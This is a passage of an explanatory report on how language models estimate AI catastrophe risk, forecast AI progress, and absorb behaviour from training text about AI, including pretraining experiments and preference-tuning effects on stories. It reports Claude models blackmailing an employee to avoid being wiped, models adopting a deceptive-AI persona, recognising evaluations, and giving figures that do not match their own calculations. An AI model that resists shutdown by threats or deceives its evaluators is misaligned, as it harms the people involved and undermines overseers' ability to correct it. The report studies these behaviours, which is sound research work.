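Some results fit less well with simple repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the ranges that models gave around them. These are associations, and price is a crude measure of capability. More capable models may also simply have memorized the literature better.

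The study used a single English prompt, and the wording of a prompt can affect the answer a good deal. When the AI company Opper asked five models to choose from ranges for their p(doom) from superintelligent AI specifically, three picked 26–50% and two picked 1–10%. A model's estimate can also shift towards the opinion its user appears to hold.

In a larger poll, Opper told roughly 50 models to build their own mathematical model of catastrophic risk and not to use anyone else's estimate. The median was 21%, and the individual answers included 1% and 64%. A higher median than Kauk's would be expected, because Opper's question covered a wider class of disasters. These polls are informal and have one published answer per model, so they cannot establish how models in general answer.

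Most models multiplied guesses for the chance that AGI arrives, the chance that its goals are wrong, and the chance that this proves fatal. The instruction had removed other people's numbers, but the answers still drew on their ideas. Qwen3.7 Plus, for example, which reached 60.6%, justified its guesses with the orthogonality thesis (Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal) and instrumental convergence.

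At least some of the models' answers did not come from the calculations printed beside them. Trinity Large Thinking calculated 10.6% but reported 7%. GPT-5.5 pro reported 1%, but the formula and inputs it listed give about 24%.

### When the newest system is an old one

A model's training text stops at a date called the training cutoff, but people keep using the model for months or years afterwards. Unless something in the conversation corrects it, the model may describe an old system as the newest and past events as still to come. For example, a model trained on *AI 2027* in 2025 could, at the end of 2026, still treat the scenario's entries for that year as predictions.

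Models are often wrong about their own cutoffs, too. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists developers' stated dates beside the dates that the models gave:

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 |

One probable reason is that people keep writing about any given month for years afterward, so the training data contains relatively little about the months just before its cutoff.

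In the Opper poll, Grok 4, released in 2025, calculated the chance of AGI before 2050 by counting 26 years, as if it were still 2024. An error of two years makes little difference to a forecast that runs to 2050, but it would ruin a scenario for 2027, because the opening would cover a period that had already passed. Putting today's date in the system prompt gives the model the correct date but no information about what happened after its training data ends.

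### How well models forecast AI progress

The most direct test is CUSP, a set of forecasting questions from *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The questions are based on 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. For each advance, a model might have to say whether it would happen by a certain date, choose the method that would achieve it, propose a method of its own, or name the month it would happen. The researchers tested six models on events after each model's cutoff.

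The models were good at recognising methods, with GPT-5.4 choosing the right one from four options in 79% of cases. But every model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing when predicting whether an advance would happen at all. The models also predicted dates that were too late, with a median error ranging from four months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4's median error was six and a half months.

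Part of this lateness comes from the design. Every event in the set had happened by March 2026, so a forecast could be too early by only a limited amount but too late by any amount. A forecaster who reasonably doubted that an advance would ever happen would also have given a late date.

Models predicted the dates of advances more accurately in AI than in most other fields. They were not better at choosing the method in AI, where they were right 53% of the time, compared with 64% in biology. Wu and colleagues scored each date as e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so an exact answer scores 1. The average for AI was 0.48, the score that a constant error of about seven months would give, compared with 0.29 for medicine and 0.20 for chemistry. On 100 AI advances, volunteers given the same background material as GPT-4o scored 0.65 for dates, compared with the model's 0.54. The volunteers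 answered after the events and had to skip any they recognised, which may have helped them a little, and GPT-4o is an old model.

Wu and colleagues also asked models to forecast results that nobody yet knew. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that operate computers, was 79.6%, and they asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is one question, and the researchers chose it as an example after they knew the result, although the models had made their forecasts beforehand.

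Human forecasters also underestimate AI progress, though not always. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test but overestimated it on a coding test, where the median forecast was 88% and the result was 81%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) found in early March that software engineering forecasts made in mid-January already looked much too conservative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses a longer-term pattern: forecasters have tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the forecast. A model trained on decades of such forecasts could well do the same.

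Language models seem to forecast less accurately when asked to tell a story. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave models questions from a forecasting tournament along with news articles. Given the same articles, the models did worse when the prompt asked for a narrative. The questions were about world events in general, so applying this result to AI scenarios is an inference. If it does apply, asking a model for a narrative like *AI 2027* is a poor way to get its most accurate estimate.

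### What an echo is worth

Even if a model's 10% estimate only repeats published ones, that doesn't make it wrong. Similarly, whether the argument for instrumental convergence is sound doesn't depend on whether it comes from Bostrom or from a student who learned it from him. A model that sets out the argument clearly is useful because readers can then check the steps.

A model's estimate of AI risk should count as additional evidence only if the estimate would be different if the risk were different. If the model would answer 10% in both a safe world and a dangerous one, because that is the figure in the literature in both, its answer should not change anyone's mind about the risk.

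Asking more models hardly helps if they share their mistakes. When N estimates have errors with an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Nobody has measured ρ for p(doom), and nobody can while the true risk is unknown. But if it were 0.5, Kauk's 241 models would be worth two independent opinions. Even at 0.1 they would be worth fewer than ten.

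Some risk researchers are more hopeful. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, discusses using models that simulate experts to supplement scarce human experts, or even replace them. It describes as promising that the models' risk estimates can correlate highly with those of human experts or with known answers. A match with known answers is good evidence of skill, but no such answers exist for AI catastrophe. Agreement with experts is fine if the aim is to approximate what they would say without the expense of asking them, but a model that only repeated expert views from its training data would also agree with them.

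Kauk considers the models' answers unlikely to be independent judgements and warns that they may suggest a consensus that does not exist among people. But Kauk allows that newer models may base their estimates partly on some knowledge of their own abilities. One proposed test is to remove published estimates from a model's training text and see whether it still gives the same figure. This would be difficult because it means removing every number people have attached to the arguments while keeping the arguments.

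### When models' scenarios become training text

People publish scenarios that models wrote, and later models can train on them. The effect is easiest to see with a single number. Let h be the average estimate in human writing, m the estimate from the previous generation of models, w the share of the relevant training text that models wrote, and b any shift that the developer's tuning adds. If a new model simply averages what it reads, its estimate is

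(1 − w)h + wm + b.

Over many generations, the estimate settles at h + b/(1 − w). If tuning adds no shift, the estimate returns to the human average. If tuning adds two percentage points each time and models wrote half the text, the estimate ends up four points above the human average. The same formula would apply to any other habit of tuned models, such as a preference for a certain kind of ending. Real training is far messier, and h may not stay fixed, because experts also consult models. A version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several anonymous rounds, already uses generative AI to help them reach agreement.

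Kauk's results are compatible with such a loop. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones, and the average did not rise. Shared human sources or similar tuning methods would explain these results equally well.

Some publishers try to keep model-written text out. LessWrong, the forum where much of the canon first appeared, automatically rejects posts that its filter classifies as written by a language model or with heavy help from one. One rejected post was a link to an article by the Forecasting Research Institute about when AI will match the best human forecasters. It is not obvious that a model wrote it, and any such filter will reject some human writing and accept some model writing. Model-written text can also reach training data through research papers and the data released with them. Kauk's paper, which has the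 10% figure in its title, was written with help from Claude Opus 5.5, and Kauk has put the models' raw answers online.

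## Training experiments that change what models read about AI

Training text about AI may affect how a model behaves as well as what it writes. Turner (2025) argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a model that learns to predict blog posts about powerful AIs with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI is misaligned if it acts against what its developers and users want, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. A chat model plays the part of an AI, so it may act the way it has learned that AIs act.

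Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a small experiment that shows how training a model on statements about an AI can change the model's behaviour. Researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German, which required combining the two sentences and applying the result to itself.

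Turner also noticed that the misbehaviour researchers find in real models closely matches what people had already predicted online. The predictions may have been right, or researchers may only look for the misbehaviour they expect. The predictions may also have helped cause it. Turner told Transformer that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical", though the mechanism was probably real.

Anthropic had some early evidence that what a model reads about AI affects its behavior. In one experiment, its researchers trained Claude on invented documents that described Claude either as constantly cheating on its tasks or as never doing so. The version that had read about cheating cheated more. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project objected that the researchers had added the documents in a separate, later stage, which gives them much more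 influence than the same text would have in the middle of a huge corpus. Even simple post-training then removed most of the effect. While training Claude 4, Anthropic also found that the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's published research, probably because the transcripts were in its training data.

### Changing only the text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis in pretraining itself. It compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. The researchers trained each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text, varying only what that text contained about AI.

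The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text from which a blocklist had removed documents about AI. The blocklist excluded any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "LLM", or that combined a word like "robot" with a negative word like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data. The list was deliberately broad, and it excluded documents such as a news report about a university discussion of military AI ethics.

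The other two models were trained on ordinary web text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. One model's documents showed AIs choosing badly in high-stakes situations, while the other model's documents showed them choosing well. Several language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents, including research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and film plot summaries.

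The test had 4,174 questions, each asking the model to choose between two actions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI safety. One question comes from a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI designs its successor. The model must either give the successor the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators.

The invented documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles but not those in the 1,503 based on textbooks, so the textbook questions test whether an effect carries over to new situations. Each prompt to a base model began with a statement that the model was an AI. The share of bad choices therefore roughly measures the model's alignment prior, the mix of well-behaved and badly behaved actions that a base model predicts for a given persona.

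| What the model read about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Web text without AI documents | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

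The figures are rates of misaligned choices. For the post-trained models, they come from tests with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant."

Guessing would give 50%, so the base model that had read ordinary web text only slightly preferred the good options. The model that had read almost nothing about AI did better, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes a model's expectations worse. But the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable text, so this comparison cannot show that stories about evil machines were responsible.

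Some of the gap may also come from a habit of answering by position. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. If a model answers by position on a share b of the questions and has a true rate r on the rest, its measured rate is

b/2 + (1 − b)r.

With most prompts, the base models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time, so b was at most 20%. With a b of 20%, a true rate of 31% would be measured as about 35%. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest position habit of the four, but the habit would have to be much stronger than this to explain a rate of 45%.

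Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate by six percentage points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions. Documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. This is good evidence that text about AIs can change what a base model predicts an AI will do. However, the textbook questions are a fairly easy test of whether the effect carries over, because the same model wrote both sets of questions from writing on the same subject.

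Adding examples of AI behaving well also worked better than removing all text about AI. In many of the added documents, the AI considers the harmful action and rejects it. Tice and colleagues think this gives a model examples to draw on in a high-stakes situation, whereas a model that has never read about such situations has none.

### What remained after post-training

The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training: about 2.15 million sample conversations, followed by preference tuning. The model trained on text about well-behaved AIs kept most of its advantage. When the system prompt described the assistant as "helpful, honest, and harmless", this model chose badly 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

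The rate for the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs fell from 51% to 27%, well below the 41% for the model trained on ordinary text. If text about bad AIs simply made a model worse, this model should have had the worst rate.

Tice and colleagues suggest that reading a lot about a kind of bad behaviour gives a model a clearer representation of it, which post-training can then target more easily. Earlier research on toxic text found a similar effect. This may be part of the explanation, but the model's rate had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, before post-training began and while the model was still reading about badly behaved AIs. The researchers found no obvious error in their set-up that would explain the fall.

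The timing of the documents also mattered. In further experiments, the researchers added the documents about badly behaved AIs only during midtraining or only in a short stage after it. These base models chose badly on about 67% and 74% of the article questions, respectively. After post-training, the rates were still about 47% and 48%, somewhat above the 41% for the model trained on ordinary text. On the textbook questions, they did hardly any worse than that model.

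In this study, text about misaligned AIs left the model worse after post-training only when the model read it late. Each training run cost roughly $35,000, and the researchers could afford only one per condition, so they could not measure how much the results would vary by chance.

The AI Futures Project considers pretraining a minor influence on a model's values compared with post-training. It points out that Claude seems to share its developer's interest in animal welfare, although most people who write online care less about it and most fictional robots have other interests. One comparison by Tice and colleagues supports this view. Their model trained on special documents about well-behaved AIs chose badly on 12% of the article questions. OLMo 3 7B, an open model of about the same size, did so on only 14% without those documents. OLMo 3 had more extensive post-training, but its pretraining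 text was also different.

The post-training that Tice and colleagues used was also a poor match for their test. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous user requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. Better-matched post-training might have reduced or removed the differences between the four models.

### Adding stories about good AIs

Good examples should improve a model if bad ones can make it worse. The AI Futures Project suggested giving an AI "one million stories of AIs behaving well and cooperating with humans". Transformer reports that one organisation received a $5,000 grant to explore an "AI fiction publishing house" for this purpose.

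In a side experiment that gave the first results for fiction, Tice and colleagues added stories to midtraining in place of their usual documents about high-stakes decisions. Some were out-of-copyright novels with an AI written into them, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The stories reduced bad choices much less than the usual documents did. The researchers suggest that novels spend most of their words on plot and scenery, and that a small model may be unable to apply a lesson about friendship to a question about designing its successor. The usual documents also resembled the test much more closely.

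Fiction worked better at Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had used blackmail in an earlier test. In one version of the test, the AI has the goal of serving American interests and can read a company's emails. It learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

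At the time, almost all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without software tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training had not prepared the model for the test. They think the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction, about how an AI would act. As evidence, they showed that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a related test about sabotaging research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

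They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave. After the same basic chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that had not been trained on the stories, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a larger experiment, a mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

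The larger experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the stories. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories described the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues believe the focus on psychological health helped, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

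This may be why the two groups had such different results with fiction. Anthropic's stories explained why the AI acted as it did, whereas Huck's companion was often a minor character. Anthropic also used larger models and a different test, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

### How far the lessons carry over

Giving reasons also helped when Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on situations much like those in the tests. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the AI did not misbehave reduced the average misbehavior rate across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

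However, training on near-copies of a test can make a model behave well on that test without making it behave well elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. It may also have recognised the test. According to a report by Redwood Research, an AI security nonprofit, cited in Transformer, Sonnet 4.5 explicitly mentioned over 80% of the time in some evaluations that it was being tested. The earlier Sonnet 4 had inferred this less than 10% of the time.

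The researchers had more success with conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a related experiment from May 2026, in which models first trained to understand their developer's specification generalised better from later alignment training.

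Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) gave a less optimistic account in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because a method can generalise better than the alternatives and still fail in many situations. But Lindsey's remark is a reason not to assume that a model trained on stories about good AIs will behave like them everywhere.

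### Whether blaming fiction excuses developers

Press coverage focused on the science fiction. Examples include *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The Ars Technica article quotes the company's explanation that the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation."

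Anthropic's experiments don't establish that science fiction caused the blackmail, because nobody removed science fiction from Claude's pretraining text and repeated the test. Stories about AIs behaving well reduced the misbehaviour, but they might have done so whatever its cause. People in thrillers and news reports also blackmail each other, so a model could have learned the tactic from text about humans.

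Even if stories about evil AI explain Claude's behavior, they are a weak excuse for it. Anthropic, not novelists, chose Claude's training data and gave it access to email after safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats. Kutasov and colleagues say plainly that gaps in the company's safety training were largely responsible, which is easy to miss in a headline about evil AI stories.

Turner never asked writers to stop warning about AI. When a reader worried that people would use the hypothesis to mock anyone who gives such warnings, Turner added a notice to the essay headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". Turner also doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of tokens. The AI Futures Project made much the same argument about its own scenarios, saying that companies should clean their training data if experiments show a serious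 problem.

Another reader of Turner's essay argued that warnings about misaligned AI would have been a mistake only if human writing were safe to train on without any text about misaligned AIs. If it is dangerous anyway, developers need the warnings to know that. Because *2001: A Space Odyssey* already exists, developers would have to filter their data to get a corpus without such text.

Developers can filter training data, but a filter has to catch roughly 90% of the relevant text to work, according to Transformer. They could instead label stories as showing good or bad AI behaviour, so that a model learns to recognise the bad kind without imitating it. Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues for filtering out descriptions of security measures too, because a misaligned AI that had never read about them would have to work out for itself how to evade them, and would be more likely to make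 a mistake that people could catch.

A science-fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article rejected the hypothesis, arguing that real AIs will seek power and resist shutdown whatever their training data contains, for the instrumental reasons that Omohundro and Bostrom gave. This argument does not explain why a small model's choices changed so much when Tice and colleagues changed only its training data. It could still be right about much more capable systems that learn to pursue goals through long reinforcement learning. Neither group of experiments tested such systems.

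### From an AI character's choices to written futures

These experiments measured which action a model assigns to an AI character, usually the model itself. Tice and colleagues counted single-letter answers to questions that began by telling the model it was an AI. Kutasov and colleagues counted blackmail and similar acts in staged situations. Neither group scored stories, scenarios or forecasts that a model wrote about the future of AI.

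What models read about AI in training probably has some effect on the AI futures they write. A model that has read millions of accounts of AIs making good decisions will presumably write more of them, at least when given openings that resemble those accounts. The size of the effect on responses to ordinary requests, such as a request for a scenario about AI in 2040, is unknown.

There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect on stories than on choices. A model that predicts good behavior from AI assistants can still write a story about one that behaves badly. The documents about well-behaved AIs also had a fairly narrow effect, barely changing the base models' answers to questions about general personality traits such as openness and agreeableness.

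The effect of a name in Anthropic's test may matter even more for fiction, because most AIs in users' stories are not called Claude. If safety training applies most strongly to a character with that name, it may influence AIs with other names much less. Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think", even after training on the constitution. So a model that behaves well as Claude could still write a convincing villain, and its good behaviour would be poor evidence about the futures it writes.

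Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could test this directly. They could give each model the same neutral openings, some for stories and some for forecasts, and count how often the AI in the text deceives people or resists shutdown. If the forecasts differed between models along with the stories, the training text would be affecting what a model presents as likely as well as the plots it writes.

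## How base models and chat models differ as writers of AI futures

A base model could continue the opening of an AI story in many ways, and post-training makes some of those continuations much more likely than others. For AI futures, this is an inference from a mathematical result about preference tuning and from experiments with stories, poems and other open-ended writing. Nobody appears to have published a matched comparison of the AI futures that a base model and its tuned versions write.

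### How preference tuning shifts the odds

Preference tuning usually begins with people choosing between pairs of answers. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people chose, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. Training for the score alone can exploit the reward model's mistakes. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a copy saved before this stage. The aim is to maximise

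average reward − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the texts the new model writes. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two models move apart.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible solution. At the optimum, the log of a text's new probability equals the log of its old probability, plus the reward divided by β, plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

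P_new(y | x) ∝ P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

Here x is the prompt and y is a complete answer to it. P_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model writes y, P_new(y | x) is the probability after tuning, and r(x, y) is the reward for y. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the reward change the probabilities more. The function exp is the exponential, and ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

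Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reference is a base model that ends half its AI stories in catastrophe and half hopefully, and that raters prefer hopeful endings by one unit of reward. With β = 1, tuning multiplies the weight of every hopeful story by e, about 2.72. The odds of catastrophe go from 1:1 to 1:2.72, a probability of about 27%. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is e², about 7.39, and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 12%.

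This result doesn't require anyone to forbid dark endings. In the usual kind of reward model, a gap of one unit means that raters choose the hopeful story over the catastrophe about 73% of the time. With β = 1, the tuned model writes hopeful endings as often as raters chose them. With β = 0.5, it writes them 88% of the time, so it favors them more strongly than the raters did.

Tuning makes catastrophes less likely but doesn't eliminate them. If all catastrophes earn the same reward, their proportions relative to one another stay the same. When a user asks for a catastrophe, most of the likely stories are dark, so tuning mainly affects which dark story the model writes. The shift away from catastrophe therefore matters most when the user leaves the ending open.

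The same arithmetic can reduce the number of plots. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten plots are equally likely and one scores three units higher than the rest. Its share rises from 10% to 69% with β = 1, and to 98% with β = 0.5. If the developer drops the penalty, the best solution puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring text, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out. Something close to this happened at OpenAI, where researchers accidentally overtrained a model on a reward for positive sentiment and its continuations ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt.

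Real models only approximate the formula, partly because developers stop training before it reaches the optimum. The old probabilities in the formula also come from the reference model, which is often an instruction-trained model rather than the base model.

### What tuning does to the range of writing

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions of it, at two sizes. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models came fairly close to an even spread, while the tuned models strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, so tuning probably exaggerated an existing bias.

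West and Potts also had people judge four-line poems that the larger base model and two of its tuned versions wrote about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Raters found the base model's poem the most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant. Their overall preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If raters judge AI scenarios the same way, preference tuning will favour pleasant futures over original ones. But four small contests are weak evidence, and none of the poems was about AI.

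Post-training also makes stories much less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 through its post-training, sampling 16 answers to each prompt. On story prompts, the base model's 16 answers had about as much variety as 6.9 completely different stories, compared with about 2.6 for the fully tuned models. In one of the tuned models, the wording became more varied while the meaning became less so, so a reader could mistake several versions of one story for different stories.

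Losing some of that range probably did little harm. A language model judge rated the tuned models' stories above the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, and a base model's variety includes stories that drift off topic or become incoherent. Karouzos and colleagues could separate good variety from bad only on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, so it is unclear how many good stories tuning removed along with the bad ones.

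Instruction training sometimes reduced variety more than preference tuning did. Averaged over 15 kinds of task, one version of the model lost 62% of the base model's variety during instruction training on answers written by two other models, and only another 4% during preference tuning. A version with more varied instruction data lost 38% and 23% at the same two stages. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone kept roughly all of the base model's variety in stories, but their stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's. The formula for preference tuning therefore explains only part of the change, and the choice of examples for instruction training can matter more.

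*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a direct comparison of how models write AI futures. It measured both what happens in the stories and how much they vary. It gave four versions of OLMo 32B the openings of 3,353 human-written stories, cut off at four different points, and sampled five continuations each time. A classifier then labelled the main emotion in each sentence. The table shows approximate results for stories from *The New Yorker*.

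| Writer of the continuation | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original author | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| Base model | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| Model after all post-training | 7.5% | 13% | 45% |

A machine uprising needs conflict, so a model that writes this little conflict may produce a mild uprising or avoid one. Sadness and loss stayed comparatively stable after instruction training. If AI stories follow the same pattern, a tuned model might write a sad future more readily than a violent one.

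Li and colleagues gave the base model only the raw text but gave the tuned models an instruction in chat format, so some of the difference between the base model and the first tuned version may come from the format. The size of the difference also varies by model. In three other families, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 55–68% in the base models to 33–39% in the tuned ones. That is slightly below the human figure of 41%, whereas OLMo fell to about half the human figure.

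Instruction-tuned models also write fiction that is easier to predict word by word than base models' fiction. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared the two kinds of model on several story collections, and the tuned models' continuations were significantly more predictable in 18 of 22 comparisons.

### Different models, similar stories

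Asking several companies' models for AI futures may add less variety than expected. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored the similarity of answers on a scale where unrelated texts usually get 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

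Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers exaggerate how similar the answers are. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The pairs collected by Jiang and colleagues scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither team had human answers to the same requests, so neither could tell how much of the remaining similarity is peculiar to models.

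Each team found at least one case in which models' answers concentrated strongly on a single idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Time drew some of the least varied answers of their 12 topics, so this is close to a worst case. Jiang and colleagues also left open whether the repetition comes from pretraining, post-training or both.

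Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by language models with stories by people. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, along with the stories people had posted in response, and had ten models write two stories for each prompt. An automated method then chose which of two stories had a plot more similar to that of a reference story. When only one of the two came from the same writer as the reference, a random choice would pick that writer's story 50% of the time. For most of the models outside the small OLMo series, the method picked it between 80% and 90% of the time.

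When the reference story and one candidate were written by people and the other candidate by a model, the method matched the reference to the human candidate only 30.8% of the time. People's stories varied so much that a typical model story was usually closer to any one of them than another human story was. Thennal D K and Hatzel describe the leading models as writing a "mean" narrative because an average lies closer to most points in a scattered group than those points lie to each other. An AI scenario of this kind could seem reasonable to almost every reader, even though a hundred people given the same request would have written a much wider range of scenarios.

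Among three tuned versions of a small OLMo model, the one with only instruction training repeated itself least. Raising its temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cut its repetition from 99% to 77%, but the same change made little difference after preference tuning. Users of preference-tuned models may therefore be unable to recover the lost variety just by raising the temperature.

The evidence on whether prompting can increase variety is mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably increased the measured variety of answers. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories and asked for one as different as possible, but the new stories were still much closer to each other than to human stories. The first test used short metaphors, which can differ in wording and imagery, while the second compared whole plots. A request for five very different AI futures might therefore produce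 five stories with different settings but much the same sequence of events.

### Why a base model is not an unbiased original

Someone who distrusts a chat model's cheerful scenario may want to see what the base model would have written. That version is free of the company's later tuning, but it still depends on the opening the model is given. If half of the base model's AI stories end in catastrophe, that figure measures how it continues a particular opening, not how risky AI is. The opening of a government memo could give a very different figure.

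A base model doesn't necessarily match human fiction. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors whose stories it was continuing. The researchers think this is because emotionally intense genres are overrepresented on the web. Post-training then pushed conflict well below the human level.

Recent base models may also have picked up chat models' habits from published text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean example of a model before tuning, but cannot rule out that newer base models such as Llama were trained on other models' output.

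Developers can deliberately add an assistant's habits during midtraining. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) states that about 6% of that model's midtraining data was two collections of instructions and answers. At least another 7% was reasoning text, much of it generated by models such as QwQ and Gemini. The developers still call the result a base model, and Karouzos and colleagues used it as the starting point for their comparisons. The full effect of teaching a model to behave as an assistant may therefore be larger than the difference they measured.

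*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a book-writing model built from a base version of Ministral 3. The developers chose a base model because chat models learn to be direct and truthful, while novels need characters who lie and narrators who withhold information. After training only on book-writing, the model still correctly answered about half of a set of school mathematics problems posed in an instruction format. The developers suspect that the base model had seen instructions during midtraining, and plan to use an older one or train their own.

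Some of this early material may be about AI itself, like the stories of admirable AIs that Anthropic has used in midtraining. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents describing a constitution's rules in various settings, then trained a model on them before giving it any sample answers. If a developer does something similar before saving its base model, the AI futures that model writes already reflect the company's wishes.

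### A fair comparison

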